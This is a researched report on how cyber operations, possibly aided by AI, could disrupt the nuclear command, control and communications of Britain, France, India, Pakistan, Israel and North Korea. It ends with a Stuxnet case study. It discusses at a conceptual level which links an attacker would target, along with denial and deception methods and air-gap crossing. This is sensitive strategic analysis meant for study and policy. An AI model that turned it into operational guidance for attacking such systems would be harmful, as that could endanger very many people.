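# Cyber and AI-enabled disruption of smaller states' nuclear command, control and communications

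## What a nuclear command system does

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, procedures, sensors and links by which a state's leaders decide on and order the use of nuclear weapons. For warheads to deter an attack, leaders must be able to learn that one is under way, somebody with authority must be able to choose a response, and the order must be able to reach a crew who can carry it out and who believe it is genuine. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, counts early-warning satellites and radars, command centres, authenticated communication networks and the forces in the field among the parts of such a system. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that American NC3 comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

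A nuclear command system exists to make retaliation believable. A second strike is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already suffered an attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, called it the cornerstone of deterrence in a 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours. As long as each side can retaliate after a first strike, neither can attack without suffering unacceptable damage in return. Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea each hold a small nuclear force, which can lose fewer weapons and command links than a large one before retaliation fails. If a state with much better AI and cyber capability could break the chain between warning and launch, those forces might not deter it at all.

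### One order, from warning to launch

The American sequence is the best documented, so it is the model here, although national arrangements differ. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) gives a detailed public account of it. Suppose an enemy fires long-range ballistic missiles at the United States. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations relay the satellite data to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command in Colorado; to US Strategic Command in Omaha, responsible for the nuclear forces; and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Ground radars with a range of about 3,000 miles detect the missiles roughly ten minutes after launch. The United States looks for warning from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, because a fault that causes a false reading from an infrared satellite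 is unlikely to affect a radar in the same way at the same time.

Staff then turn signals into a judgement. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* divides the work into four steps:

- surveillance, which means detecting an event and reporting it;
- correlation, in which staff combine the sensor data with intelligence;
- warning, in which they check that the information is valid, partly by voice calls to the sensor sites;
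- assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that an attack is in progress.

Software already does some of this work. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes rule-based programs that identify a launch and its trajectory and send the result to human operators for validation. It also describes Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that merges data from more than 300 sensors. The final assessment still depends partly on the judgement of NORAD's commander. Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, told Knight-Boyle that officers can be very confident in a warning but almost never certain.

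If confidence is high enough, officers bring more and more senior people into an emergency conference until the president joins it. In a massive surprise attack they would probably call the president straight away. The president hears the assessment and can choose from a book of prepared strike plans, which a military aide always keeps nearby, or ask for a new plan if time allows. Missiles from Russian territory could arrive in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in half that time. The Congressional Research Service reports an estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and decide.

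That deadline applies only if the president wants to launch before the attack does its damage. The president could also wait, because submarines at sea might survive the attack and bombers can leave their bases early. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, adds that in some crises leaders would have days or weeks to deliberate. Which parts of NC3 a state most needs depends on when it plans to launch. A state that plans to launch on warning depends heavily on its sensors, while one that plans to absorb the attack and then retaliate can tolerate poor warning but needs a leader, a working communications link and a weapon to survive.

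After choosing a plan, the president reads a code from a card known as the biscuit. The code confirms the president's identity but does not launch any weapons. The command centre in the Pentagon then converts the order into an encrypted Emergency Action Message, reportedly about 150 characters long, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. According to Knight-Boyle, the staff could send it within a minute. It can travel by telephone line, undersea cable, satellite and relay aircraft. If the fixed command centres are destroyed, airborne command posts can take over, and one type of aircraft can launch land-based missiles itself.

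The crews check the order by taking a sealed card from a safe and comparing its codes with those in the message. On a submarine, the launch reportedly needs four people, and the missiles are ready about 15 minutes after the order arrives. On land, five crews of two officers share each squadron of 50 missiles. They enter the number of the strike plan, unlock the missiles and turn their keys at the set time. Two of the five crews are enough to launch, so the other three could refuse or lose contact without stopping it. Land-based missiles can leave their silos as little as two minutes after the order.

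Nobody can recall or disarm a missile after launch. Whether it reaches its target then depends on its engines, guidance system and target data. In peacetime, American land-based missiles are aimed at the open ocean, and they receive real targets only when the crew enters the plan. Even a missile that launches perfectly is therefore useless if its target data or guidance are wrong.

### Positive and negative control

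American doctrine sums up the demands on this sequence as "always" and "never". *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) explains that crews must always be able to carry out a presidential launch order, whatever the conditions, and that no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without the president's authority. Positive control is the assurance that crews will fire the weapons when they receive a valid order, and negative control the assurance that nobody will fire them without one.

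US Strategic Command treats positive control as measurable. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) examines an instruction that the institute obtained under freedom of information law. The instruction includes a figure for the probability that crews will receive a valid launch message and take every action needed to commit the weapon. An attacker could lower that probability by making the message less likely to arrive, without interfering with the missiles themselves.

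The two kinds of control are in tension. Lindsay points out that a weapon kept ready to fire at a moment's notice is easier to fire by mistake, while one behind many safeguards is easier for an enemy to destroy or deactivate in a crisis. The United States has tried favoring each kind. In the 1950s it had almost no early warning and no efficient way to pass an order from the president to the forces. President Eisenhower responded with pre-delegation, in which a leader authorizes subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. Instructions he approved in 1959 allowed certain commanders to answer a major attack with nuclear weapons if they could not reach him or had no time to try. This improved positive control because an enemy could no longer count on preventing American retaliation by cutting off the president.

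Delegating launch authority to commanders weakened negative control. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, warned Kennedy that a subordinate commander who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president might start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative. President Johnson reduced the delegated authority in 1968, and his successors gradually withdrew the rest. Knight-Boyle reports that submarine crews could physically launch their missiles without contact with the national leadership until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting the missiles with coded locks.

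The locks stop a rogue captain from firing, but they also stop a loyal captain who never receives the message with the codes. They therefore made the communication link a more valuable target. Knight-Boyle attributes the general retreat from pre-delegation partly to better warning and communications, which made it safer to require an order from the top. Requiring that order is riskier for a government that cannot pay for links of that quality.

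### Three ways to stop retaliation

Winter-Levy and Lalwani name three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could destroy the opponent's whole arsenal before it is used, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the NC3 networks that support the launch decision and carry the order. Or it could build missile defences good enough to intercept whatever the opponent fires back.

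Destroying the weapons is a form of counterforce, an attack on an opponent's nuclear weapons or their command system rather than its cities. The attacker has to find every submarine and mobile launcher and hit them all at nearly the same time, and a single submarine that escapes may ruin the plan. Interception is also difficult, mainly because decoys cost far less than interceptors. Winter-Levy put the price of one American system at around $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and it might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but certainly not Russia's.

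Disabling NC3 appeals to attackers because they need not find the weapons if the order to use them never arrives. The idea is much older than modern AI. Lindsay describes Canopy Wing, a Cold War programme that combined electronic warfare with information operations to degrade Soviet control of nuclear and conventional forces. Jones (2019), in *Counter Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, argues that denying a country the use of its nuclear forces could be the key to avoiding or limiting the damage from a pending strike. Jones also warns that doing so could provoke unexpected actions, including a nuclear response, if the weapons remain intact.

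An attacker could try to disrupt a command system with bombs as well as computers. But some command bunkers lie around 700 metres underground, Lalwani noted, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon, and being able to find them more easily would not change that. Winter-Levy thinks AI is most likely to matter through cyber operations, and regards these as the hardest part of the problem to assess. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation, since some states have arranged for it to go ahead after their leaders are dead.

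### Four effects of a cyber attack

"Cyber attack" covers operations with very different consequences for a launch order. Four effects are worth keeping apart.

By spying, an attacker learns where forces are, how a network fits together and what procedures the crews follow. This knowledge doesn't stop anything by itself, but the attacker can use it to guide missiles to their targets. Any later sabotage also depends on it because, as Lindsay stresses, almost every cyber operation needs custom engineering and considerable intelligence work for its particular target. The attacker has to keep the intrusion secret, since a defender who discovers it can end the attacker's access by repairing or rearranging the network.

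An attack can delay the sequence without stopping it, for example by adding a quarter of an hour to an assessment or forcing an order onto a slower route. The attacker gains little from this against a state that can wait, because that state can still retaliate later. Delay becomes dangerous when combined with other attacks. Winter-Levy suggests that a cyber operation could hold up a response long enough for the attacker to track down submarines and mobile launchers.

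Denial makes a function completely unavailable for as long as it is needed. Lindsay's examples are disconnecting the sensors that detect an incoming attack and disabling the commands that trigger a counterattack. Operators usually notice denial because a screen goes blank or a line goes dead, and they can then switch to a backup or conclude that war has begun.

Deception leaves the equipment running but feeds false information to it or to the people who rely on it. Staff at a warning centre might see no missiles during an attack, or see missiles that do not exist. Deception may also target a leader's judgement instead of a sensor. Lieutenant General Shanahan describes how an adversary could use deepfake audio or video to fabricate statements by senior political or military leaders. Deception can have a greater effect than denial because nobody switches to the backup while the main system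 seems to work. It is also harder, because the false information has to agree with every other source the staff consult.

Delay and denial of a launch order weaken positive control, which is what an attacker who fears retaliation wants. Deception can weaken either positive or negative control. A false all-clear may keep leaders from ordering a launch they would otherwise have ordered, while a false alarm or a forged order could cause the launch the attacker hoped to prevent.

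A state would have a decisive AI advantage in cyber operations if its AI systems could find flaws in an opponent's NC3, and build and run attacks that exploit them, faster than the opponent could detect and repair the damage, even with its own AI. The lead would have to be large enough for the attacker to disable every path that retaliation depends on, at a time it chose. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large AI lead could upset mutual deterrence, while Winter-Levy considers it an open question whether AI will help cyber attackers or defenders more.

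## How six smaller nuclear states command their weapons

The six smaller nuclear states run very different command systems, so how much an attacker has to break varies from state to state. Together they hold a little over 1,000 warheads, about a twelfth of the world total. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists about 290 warheads for France in January 2026, 190 for India, 170 for Pakistan, 90 for Israel and 60 for North Korea. Britain stopped publishing its numbers in 2021. Its ceiling until then was 225, and Kristensen and Korda do not think the arsenal grew in 2025, so about 225 remains a reasonable figure.

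These are estimates, based mainly on what analysts can see of each force and on how much plutonium and enriched uranium each state has probably made. Public knowledge of command arrangements is patchier. Britain has released some of its procedures, while Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons. Governments that publish anything usually say who may order the use of nuclear weapons but rarely explain how that order is transmitted, which is what a cyber attacker would most need to know.

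### Britain

Only the prime minister can authorize the use of British nuclear weapons, as the UK government's *The UK's nuclear deterrent* confirmed in August 2026. The fullest public account of what happens next is *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019). Gower, a retired rear admiral who worked closely on the system between 2008 and 2014, used only public information. In a crisis, the prime minister may name deputies who can take the decision if the prime minister dies. Ministers and officials advise the prime minister, but the armed forces' only formal role in the decision is to explain whether an option is feasible. Gower considers this unique among nuclear states.

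Britain gets early warning from American satellites and from a large radar at Fylingdales in Yorkshire, which is part of the American warning network. British retaliation does not depend on either, because one of four submarines is always on patrol, hidden in the deep ocean, and can wait before firing. According to the UK government's *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021* (2021), the patrolling submarine was at several days' notice to fire, and its missiles had not been aimed at any state since 1994. In a crisis the prime minister can secretly shorten that notice and send target data.

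A launch order would start at one of several secure sites in and around London. The main one is a targeting centre in a bunker deep beneath the Ministry of Defence in Whitehall. The prime minister chooses a target package, and staff draft a message containing its code, the launch time and any constraints. Once the prime minister authenticates the message, two cleared operators handle it together at every stage. They encode it with two separate sets of cryptographic material and transmit it by several routes, at least one of which should survive a devastating attack on Britain. On the submarine, two officers other than the captain authenticate and decode it with matching sets of cryptographic material.

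A British submarine on patrol does not reply to London's messages, because a transmission could reveal its position, so Britain tests the links in advance. London sends drill messages to every patrol, using separate encryption so that nobody can mistake them for real orders, and some drills continue to a simulated launch. Gower reports that the system has never failed to deliver a test firing message on demand. This is good evidence that the system is reliable in peacetime, but weaker evidence that it would withstand a capable attacker who had held back an intrusion until a war. Gower accepts that nobody can rehearse the whole system under nuclear attack.

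Britain keeps the warheads on the missiles while a submarine is in service. It draws the missiles from a common pool at an American base in Georgia, where they also go for maintenance. British submarines have no coded locks like those American submarines received in the 1990s, so a crew needs nothing from London to make the weapons work. Gower infers that each submarine sails with all the information it needs to strike a wide range of possible adversaries.

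A launch order still depends on the crew's willingness to carry it out. In a published reply to Gower, Robert Forsyth, a former second-in-command of a British missile submarine, recalled agreeing privately with a fellow officer not to fire without positive signs that Britain was under attack. Gower called this insubordination and said it had left a gaping hole in British security. If other officers have made similar pacts, a crew might refuse an order that was delivered perfectly, and an attacker who could hide the signs of an attack would make refusal more likely.

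### The letters of last resort

Each British prime minister writes to the commanding officer of every Trident submarine with a final instruction in case a strike on London kills the prime minister and every deputy and wrecks the transmitters. The prime minister writes these letters soon after taking office, following a briefing from Cabinet Office staff on the options. According to Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse*, the letters are identical and handwritten, and each is kept in a safe inside another safe. Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026, so a new set was due then.

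Only the prime minister who writes the letter knows what it says. In 2016 the *Guardian* listed four options that prime ministers reportedly consider: retaliate, sail to Australia, join the American command if it still exists, or let the captain decide. *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains* (Pashby, 2026) describes an attempt to confirm the list under freedom of information law. In July 2026 the Ministry of Defence replied that it held nothing on the options, that the Cabinet Office administers the letters, and that nobody keeps old ones. The letters are secret so that an enemy cannot rule out an order to retaliate, even if the prime minister has forbidden it.

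Before opening the letter, the captain must establish that Britain's government is gone. Gower says only that the process is exhaustive, has many stages and takes considerable time. According to The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews*, the crew uses several methods to listen for transmissions from different levels of the navy and the Ministry of Defence. If it hears none, it listens for BBC Radio 4, the national speech station. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear policy, carried an account in which one of the last tests, lasting several days, is whether the station's morning news programme *Today* has gone off the air.

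No official document confirms the radio test, and it may have changed. WorldDAB's *Radio 4 broadcasts on Long Wave end on 27 June 2026* (2026) carries a BBC notice announcing the end of the service that ships far from Britain could most easily receive. The naval history blog Naval Gazing (2026) offers only a guess that crews might now use satellite internet. Because the captain has to find many channels silent, the loss of one matters less than it may seem.

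### France

Under French regulations, only the president can order nuclear use, and the chief of the defence staff has the order carried out. The president has a protected command post, known as Jupiter, beneath the Élysée Palace. Low-frequency radio, which penetrates seawater, carries messages to the submarines. The backup routes and the authentication procedure are secret.

France, like Britain, keeps at least one missile submarine at sea. Kristensen and Korda name the two as the only states besides Russia and the United States that clearly keep nuclear-armed ballistic missiles on high alert. France also has nuclear cruise missiles for its Rafale fighters and plans two more nuclear-capable squadrons by 2035. An attacker therefore has to stop two forces that use different communications. The aircraft are easier to find because they sit at known bases until they disperse or take off.

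France has limited early warning and relies on American satellite data. It tested the detection of missile launches with two experimental satellites between 2009 and 2011, but no operational French system followed. If the president dies, the president of the Senate temporarily takes over under the constitution. France has never said whether anyone else could give a nuclear order in the first hours, or whether French submarine captains carry anything like the British letters.

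### India

India published the outline of its system in January 2003. Only a Political Council under the prime minister can authorize nuclear use. An Executive Council under the national security adviser advises it and carries out its directives, and a military Strategic Forces Command manages the weapons. The government said it had approved alternate chains of command for retaliation "in all eventualities", but did not say who was in them. India also promised not to use nuclear weapons first, except possibly in response to a chemical or biological attack.

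That policy lets India tolerate poor warning. It has long-range radars for its missile defences, developed partly from Israeli technology, but no known satellites that detect missile launches. Missiles from Pakistan would arrive within minutes, so any warning would leave little time to act.

For many years analysts believed that India kept its warheads apart from its missiles, with civilian scientists holding some of the components. That arrangement protects against a rogue launch, but it requires several organizations to communicate and move material before anyone can fire. The arrangement is now changing. Kristensen and Korda point to India's submarine patrols and the missiles it keeps in sealed canisters, and they think India may have begun to put a few warheads on one submarine for occasional voyages. The Wire's *India deploys 12 nuclear warheads mounted on missiles during peacetime*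 gives SIPRI's estimate as 12 warheads, which India has not confirmed. A submarine with warheads aboard may need only a valid order to fire, but India has not disclosed whether its crew also needs a code from shore.

### Pakistan

Pakistan's National Command Authority, a committee of ministers and military chiefs under the prime minister, decides on nuclear use. Its secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, handles planning and security, and the army, navy and air force each have a strategic command. In practice, the army has long dominated the system. A constitutional amendment in November 2025 strengthened its position by creating a Commander of the National Strategic Command, whom the prime minister appoints from the army on the army chief's recommendation. The amendment does not define the commander's place in the launch sequence.

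Kristensen and Korda describe Pakistan's land and air nuclear forces as well established and its sea-based force as still under development and test. Pakistani officials have said that the weapons have coded locks, and outside analysts generally think that the warheads are kept apart from their missiles in peacetime. If so, Pakistan would have to bring warheads to aircraft and mobile launchers in a war, disperse them, and keep in touch with each one. Some of its missiles have ranges of well under 100 kilometres and would have to operate close to Indian troops. Analysts have argued for years over whether commanders there would receive launch authority in advance. Officials insist that control is central, but no public document settles the question.

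Pakistan has air-defence radars but no known missile-warning satellites. It also has no public plan for succession within its command authority, although a committee whose members are in different places is more likely to have a survivor than a single leader is to survive. In May 2025 Indian aircraft and missiles struck Pakistani air and missile bases that Kristensen and Korda assess to have nuclear missions. Both governments took steps to keep the fighting conventional, but the strikes show that Pakistan's nuclear bases can be attacked in a war that neither side intends to be nuclear.

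### Israel

Israel has neither confirmed nor denied its arsenal for more than half a century, so it has published no doctrine, chain of command or launch procedure. Historians infer that the prime minister must approve any use, perhaps together with the defence minister. It is not publicly known how an order would reach the weapons or what would happen if both ministers died.

Kristensen and Korda list Israel's nuclear delivery systems as Jericho ballistic missiles and fighter aircraft that can carry nuclear or conventional weapons. Other analysts add cruise missiles on submarines. Most analysts assume that Israel stores warheads separately from their delivery systems in peacetime, but they infer this from its policy of ambiguity, and nobody outside the country has verified it.

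Israel's early warning is much better documented, because it uses the same sensors against conventional missiles. Israel has its own long-range radars, and the United States has operated another in the Negev desert since 2008. American satellites also detect launches. Of the six states, Israel probably has the best warning for its size, though part of the system belongs to the United States.

### North Korea

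North Korea has published its rules to deter attempts to kill its leader. A September 2022 law gives Kim Jong Un sole command of all its nuclear weapons, with help from a nuclear command organization whose members he appoints. Under Article 3, if the command-and-control system is "placed in danger by hostile forces' attacks", then "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". The strike would follow a plan decided in advance, against targets that include the source of the attack and the enemy's command.

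A separate article of the law allows Kim to strike first if a nuclear or non-nuclear attack on the leadership or the nuclear command has begun, or if North Korea judges one to be close. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider 2026) quotes a companion clause on a "fatal military attack against important strategic objects", which also need only be "judged to be on the horizon". The law does not mention cyber attacks, but its wording does not exclude them.

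"Automatically" could mean either that a computer fires the missiles or that officers follow orders decided in advance. There is no public evidence of a machine that launches them without people. North Korean state media have described a nuclear management system called Haekbangasoe, or "nuclear trigger", and reported its use in a 2024 drill, but did not explain how it works.

In May 2026 South Korea's government released the text of a revised North Korean constitution. Article 89 gives command of the nuclear forces to Kim as chairman of the State Affairs Commission and allows him to delegate authority over their use to the state nuclear command organization. Some press reports confused the constitution with the 2022 law. Fox News presented the "automatically and immediately" provision as part of an updated policy, and The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* placed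 it in a revised Article 3, but the 2022 law already contained it.

Analysts disagree about how much the constitution changed. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) describes the change as North Korea's first mention of nuclear delegation and a possible move towards a less centralized system. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) calls it highly probable that the article only makes public a plan that has existed for years. 38 North's reading is stronger on substance, because a strike after the command system is lost already requires somebody other than Kim to act. But the explicit power to delegate is new in the constitution, and Kim could use it before or after an attack. It is unknown whether he would trust subordinates that far.

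The rest is mostly inference. North Korea has ground radars but no known missile-warning satellites. It probably keeps its warheads in storage in peacetime, and a growing share of its missiles is on mobile launchers.

### The six arrangements compared

In the table, "O" marks an official statement or law, "R" an account from former officials or the press, and "I" an inference by analysts. All warhead figures are estimates.

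| State | Warheads, January 2026 | Early warning | Who can order use | Route of the order | Warheads in peacetime | If leaders die or links fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 225 (I) | Fylingdales radar, American satellites (O) | Prime minister (O) | London bunker, then several radio routes (R) | On submarine missiles (R) | Named deputies (R), letters of last resort (O) |
| France | 290 (I) | Mainly American satellites (R) | President (O) | Defence staff (O), low-frequency radio (R) | On submarine missiles (I) | Senate president succeeds (O), submarine orders unknown |
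| India | 190 (I) | Ground radars (R) | Political Council under prime minister (O) | Strategic Forces Command (O), links unknown | Mostly apart, perhaps 12 on missiles (I) | Alternate chains exist (O), details unknown |
| Pakistan | 170 (I) | Air-defence radars (I) | National Command Authority (O) | Service strategic commands (O), links unknown | Apart from missiles (I) | Unknown |
| Israel | 90 (I) | Own radars, American radar and satellites (R) | Prime minister, perhaps with defence minister (I) | Unknown | Apart from missiles (I) | Unknown |
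| North Korea | 60 (I) | Ground radars (I) | Kim Jong Un (O) | Nuclear command organization (O), links unknown | Probably apart (I) | Delegation and "automatic" strike (O) |

### Which differences matter for a cyber attack

In peacetime, Britain relies on a single submarine for assured retaliation. To cut it off from orders, an attacker would have to block every radio route to its receiver. The submarine never replies to messages, so neither London nor an eavesdropper could tell whether one had arrived. Even if every route were blocked, the crew would still have working weapons and the prime minister's letter of instructions in the safe. The attacker would gain several days to find the submarine.

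To disable a force of mobile launchers, an attacker has to stop orders from reaching dozens of crews, any one of which might fire. But these crews also need more from their commanders than a submarine does. Before the launch order, they need instructions to disperse, a warhead if they do not have one, and perhaps an unlocking code. Each message gives an attacker another chance to interfere, and an attack early in a crisis could prevent warheads from leaving their depots. The Institute for the Study of War notes that North Korean units hiding in remote areas might lose contact with central command and take no part in any retaliation. Delegating launch authority to such units is one remedy, but it carries its own dangers.

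An attacker would gain less by targeting warning systems in these states than in the United States. None of the six is known to have its own working satellites for detecting missile launches, and Britain, France and India can retaliate after an attack has landed. North Korea is an exception because its law permits a first strike if an attack is judged to be near. It has few sensors, so its officers would have little means of checking a false report.

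Small states also command their weapons from few places. Schneider argues that a network's structure determines what a cyber attack can do to it, and that highly centralized command nodes can give states reasons to escalate deliberately. A British prime minister has several sites near one city, and Kim has a small organization under personal control. This concentrates the damage from a successful intrusion. An intrusion may still be difficult, because a short chain of people passing an authenticated message may offer fewer ways in than a large digital network. Outsiders do not know how much of any of these six systems runs on connected computers.

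India, Pakistan and North Korea have missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and France, India, Israel and Pakistan have aircraft that can carry either type of weapon. If nuclear and conventional missions also share radios or command posts, which analysts call entanglement, malware meant for a conventional air campaign could accidentally reach the nuclear force.

Dependence on foreign suppliers matters most for early warning. Britain, France and Israel all use American satellite data, so an intruder in the American network might deceive an ally without entering the ally's own systems. The United States could also withhold the data. British missiles in flight are less exposed because they steer by internal instruments and the stars and do not need GPS. North Korea has bought missile parts abroad, and a supplier or an intelligence service can tamper with such parts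 long before a launch.

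## Stuxnet and the limits of sabotage at a distance

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant between about 2007 and 2010. Lindsay calls it the first computer attack known to have caused physical damage across a border. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, under the code name Olympic Games, though neither government has acknowledged it. The plant had no role in ordering or launching weapons, but it was secret and well guarded, and its control systems had no internet connection. The operation is therefore the closest well-documented parallel to a cyber attack on NC3.

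*The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) recounts how Stuxnet began, relying largely on the journalist David Sanger's interviews with American officials. President George W. Bush saw two poor options: support an Israeli air strike on Natanz, or keep negotiating and risk giving Iran time to expand its nuclear programme. He asked for a third, and US Strategic Command proposed a cyber operation.

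### How the operation worked

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. Iran's model, the IR-1, was an old European design that broke often. Iran coped by building replacements faster than the machines failed, and by installing a protection system that closed valves around a failing centrifuge so that its neighbours could keep running. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), a German control-systems specialist's analysis of Stuxnet's code, identifies two attacks. One used the protection system to attack the centrifuges, and the other changed their speed.

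Stuxnet required detailed knowledge of the plant it targeted. Its attack code acted only where it found particular industrial controllers connected to particular equipment. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Natanz regularly, but Iran never let them examine the control equipment closely. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) conclude in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that, if Natanz was the target, the attackers knew things the inspectors did not.

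The attackers also needed a place to test the malware. Langner infers that they built a working replica of the target and ran it with real uranium gas, because changes in pressure and speed affect an empty centrifuge quite differently from one filled with gas. Schneier, in *More Stuxnet News*, quotes a *New York Times* report that Israel had tested the malware at Dimona, its nuclear site, on centrifuges nearly identical to Iran's.

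The first attack, on the protection system, was apparently active by late 2007, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). It trapped gas inside the centrifuges, which raised the pressure and strained their rotors. Meanwhile, the software looped 21 seconds of recorded normal readings, so the operators' screens and automatic alarms showed nothing wrong.

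In 2009 the attackers switched to a simpler attack on the centrifuges' speed. The software ran the centrifuges about a third too fast for 15 minutes, and about a month later slowed them almost to a stop, then brought them back up. Many accounts, including Aanonsen's, say operators saw recorded readings during this attack too, but Langner found the recording only in the earlier version. The later version suspended the plant's normal control program, so any display of rotor speed would have stayed frozen at its last normal value. This deception was cruder, and Langner thinks staff could have heard the machines slowing down if they had taken off their ear protectors.

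Both attacks aimed to shorten the centrifuges' lives rather than destroy them suddenly, so the damage looked like the breakdowns Iran already had. Langner argues that the pressure attack could have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once, but Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily.

### Crossing the air gap

An air gap physically separates a computer system from outside networks, but the separation is rarely complete because someone has to install software, make repairs and bring in spare parts. An attacker who cannot reach the isolated system can try to compromise a person or device that will. Albright and colleagues suggest that Natanz staff unknowingly carried Stuxnet in on a removable drive. Langner points to contractors, whose laptops had legitimate access to the plant and much weaker security. No public evidence identifies the person or device that carried it.

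Saboteurs can also cross an air gap by altering equipment before delivery, which the customer then installs. Albright and colleagues cite press reports that a foreign intelligence service had sabotaged power units Iran bought in Turkey for its centrifuges.

The 2007 version of Stuxnet could infect a computer only if somebody installed it directly or opened an infected engineering file. The 2009 version could copy itself across trusted networks and removable drives, so Langner suspects that the attackers had lost their access to the people who carried the earlier version. The newer version also used several zero-days, software flaws unknown to those who could repair them. These changes gave it more ways into the plant but made it much easier to discover. It reached roughly 100,000 computers around the world, and in 2010 a small Belarusian antivirus company noticed it.

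The attackers also had little control once the software was inside. According to Langner, they had no technical way to switch off the code on infected controllers. In August 2010 Iran blocked the connection to the servers the attackers had used to monitor and update the campaign, and Stuxnet then ran entirely on instructions written in advance.

### Centrifuges lost and time gained

The usual estimate that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges comes from Albright and colleagues, who worked from IAEA inspection reports. Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges installed in November 2009. By the end of January 2010, Iran had disconnected 1,804 of them, which made up 11 of the 18 groups in one section of the plant, and it replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around that time. Stuxnet's code contained a motor frequency of 1,064 cycles per second, which matches the normal setting of the IR-1 centrifuge. President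 Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted in November 2010 that foreign software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges".

This is good circumstantial evidence, but it does not prove that Stuxnet broke those machines. Officials close to the IAEA said that up to a tenth of the centrifuges could fail in an ordinary year, which would be more than 800 at a plant of that size. Albright and colleagues considered a bad batch of parts as another explanation, and they could not confirm that Natanz used the speed-control devices the code targeted. Langner says that nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected.

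Estimates of the time gained differ even more. Langner puts the setback at two years. American officials claimed 18 months to two years, according to *Stuxnet*, an article in *Inquiries Journal*. Albright's institute was more cautious. Its February 2011 update, quoted in Iran Times, found that the attack delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 but did not stop "or even delay" the build-up of enriched uranium. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of any impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and suggests that Iran may have gained from the episode. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?* reports her reasoning that Iran became more careful about protecting its sites, while the rest of the world relaxed, believing the programme was badly damaged.

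Analysts disagree about how much damage Stuxnet did partly because they measure different things. The loss of about 1,000 centrifuges looks serious, particularly because Iran may have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 in all, but monthly output of enriched uranium rose during the same winter that the centrifuges were failing. The Cato Institute notes that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold, from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Iran might have expanded faster without the attack, but any figure for the delay depends on a guess about how much faster. The evidence for the lost centrifuges is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a two-year delay.

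The effects of physical attacks on the same site were less disputed. Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* describes an explosion and fire at Natanz in July 2020 that destroyed about three-quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant. Israel and the United States bombed Natanz in June 2025, 15 years after Stuxnet was discovered.

### Two readings of Stuxnet

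Lindsay gave the main sceptical reading in a 2013 article, *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*. He argued that Stuxnet supports the opposite of the popular view that the internet favours weak states over strong ones and attackers over defenders. In his account, a cyber weapon of this kind is so complex that only a strong state can build one, and it adds only marginally to the power that state already has over a weaker one.

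Lindsay restated the case in 2014 in an exchange with the political scientist Lucas Kello, published as *A Cyber Disagreement*. The Bush administration had reportedly authorized $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme, on top of what American and Israeli intelligence agencies had already spent on skills and infrastructure. Iran's defences were poor, with default passwords still in use and publicly known flaws unrepaired, but the attackers still spent years on reconnaissance and limited the damage for fear of being caught. Kello had admired the operation's stealth. Lindsay replied that the need for stealth also limited what the operation could attempt, because the attack could achieve nothing once Iran knew about it.

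The opposing reading is that Stuxnet showed the hardest steps are possible. The attackers got malware into an isolated plant and deceived its operators, and Iran did not understand what was happening for years. Kello treats the case as evidence that cyber weapons expand the harm states can do to each other short of war. Langner argues that anyone who relies mainly on air gaps for defence has misunderstood the attack, since almost every industrial or military site depends on contractors. He also thinks the attackers chose to hold back and could have done far more damage. Jason Healey, a cyber strategy scholar whom Aanonsen cites, similarly suggests that cyber operations in general may have had modest effects so far only because states have been unwilling to take bigger risks.

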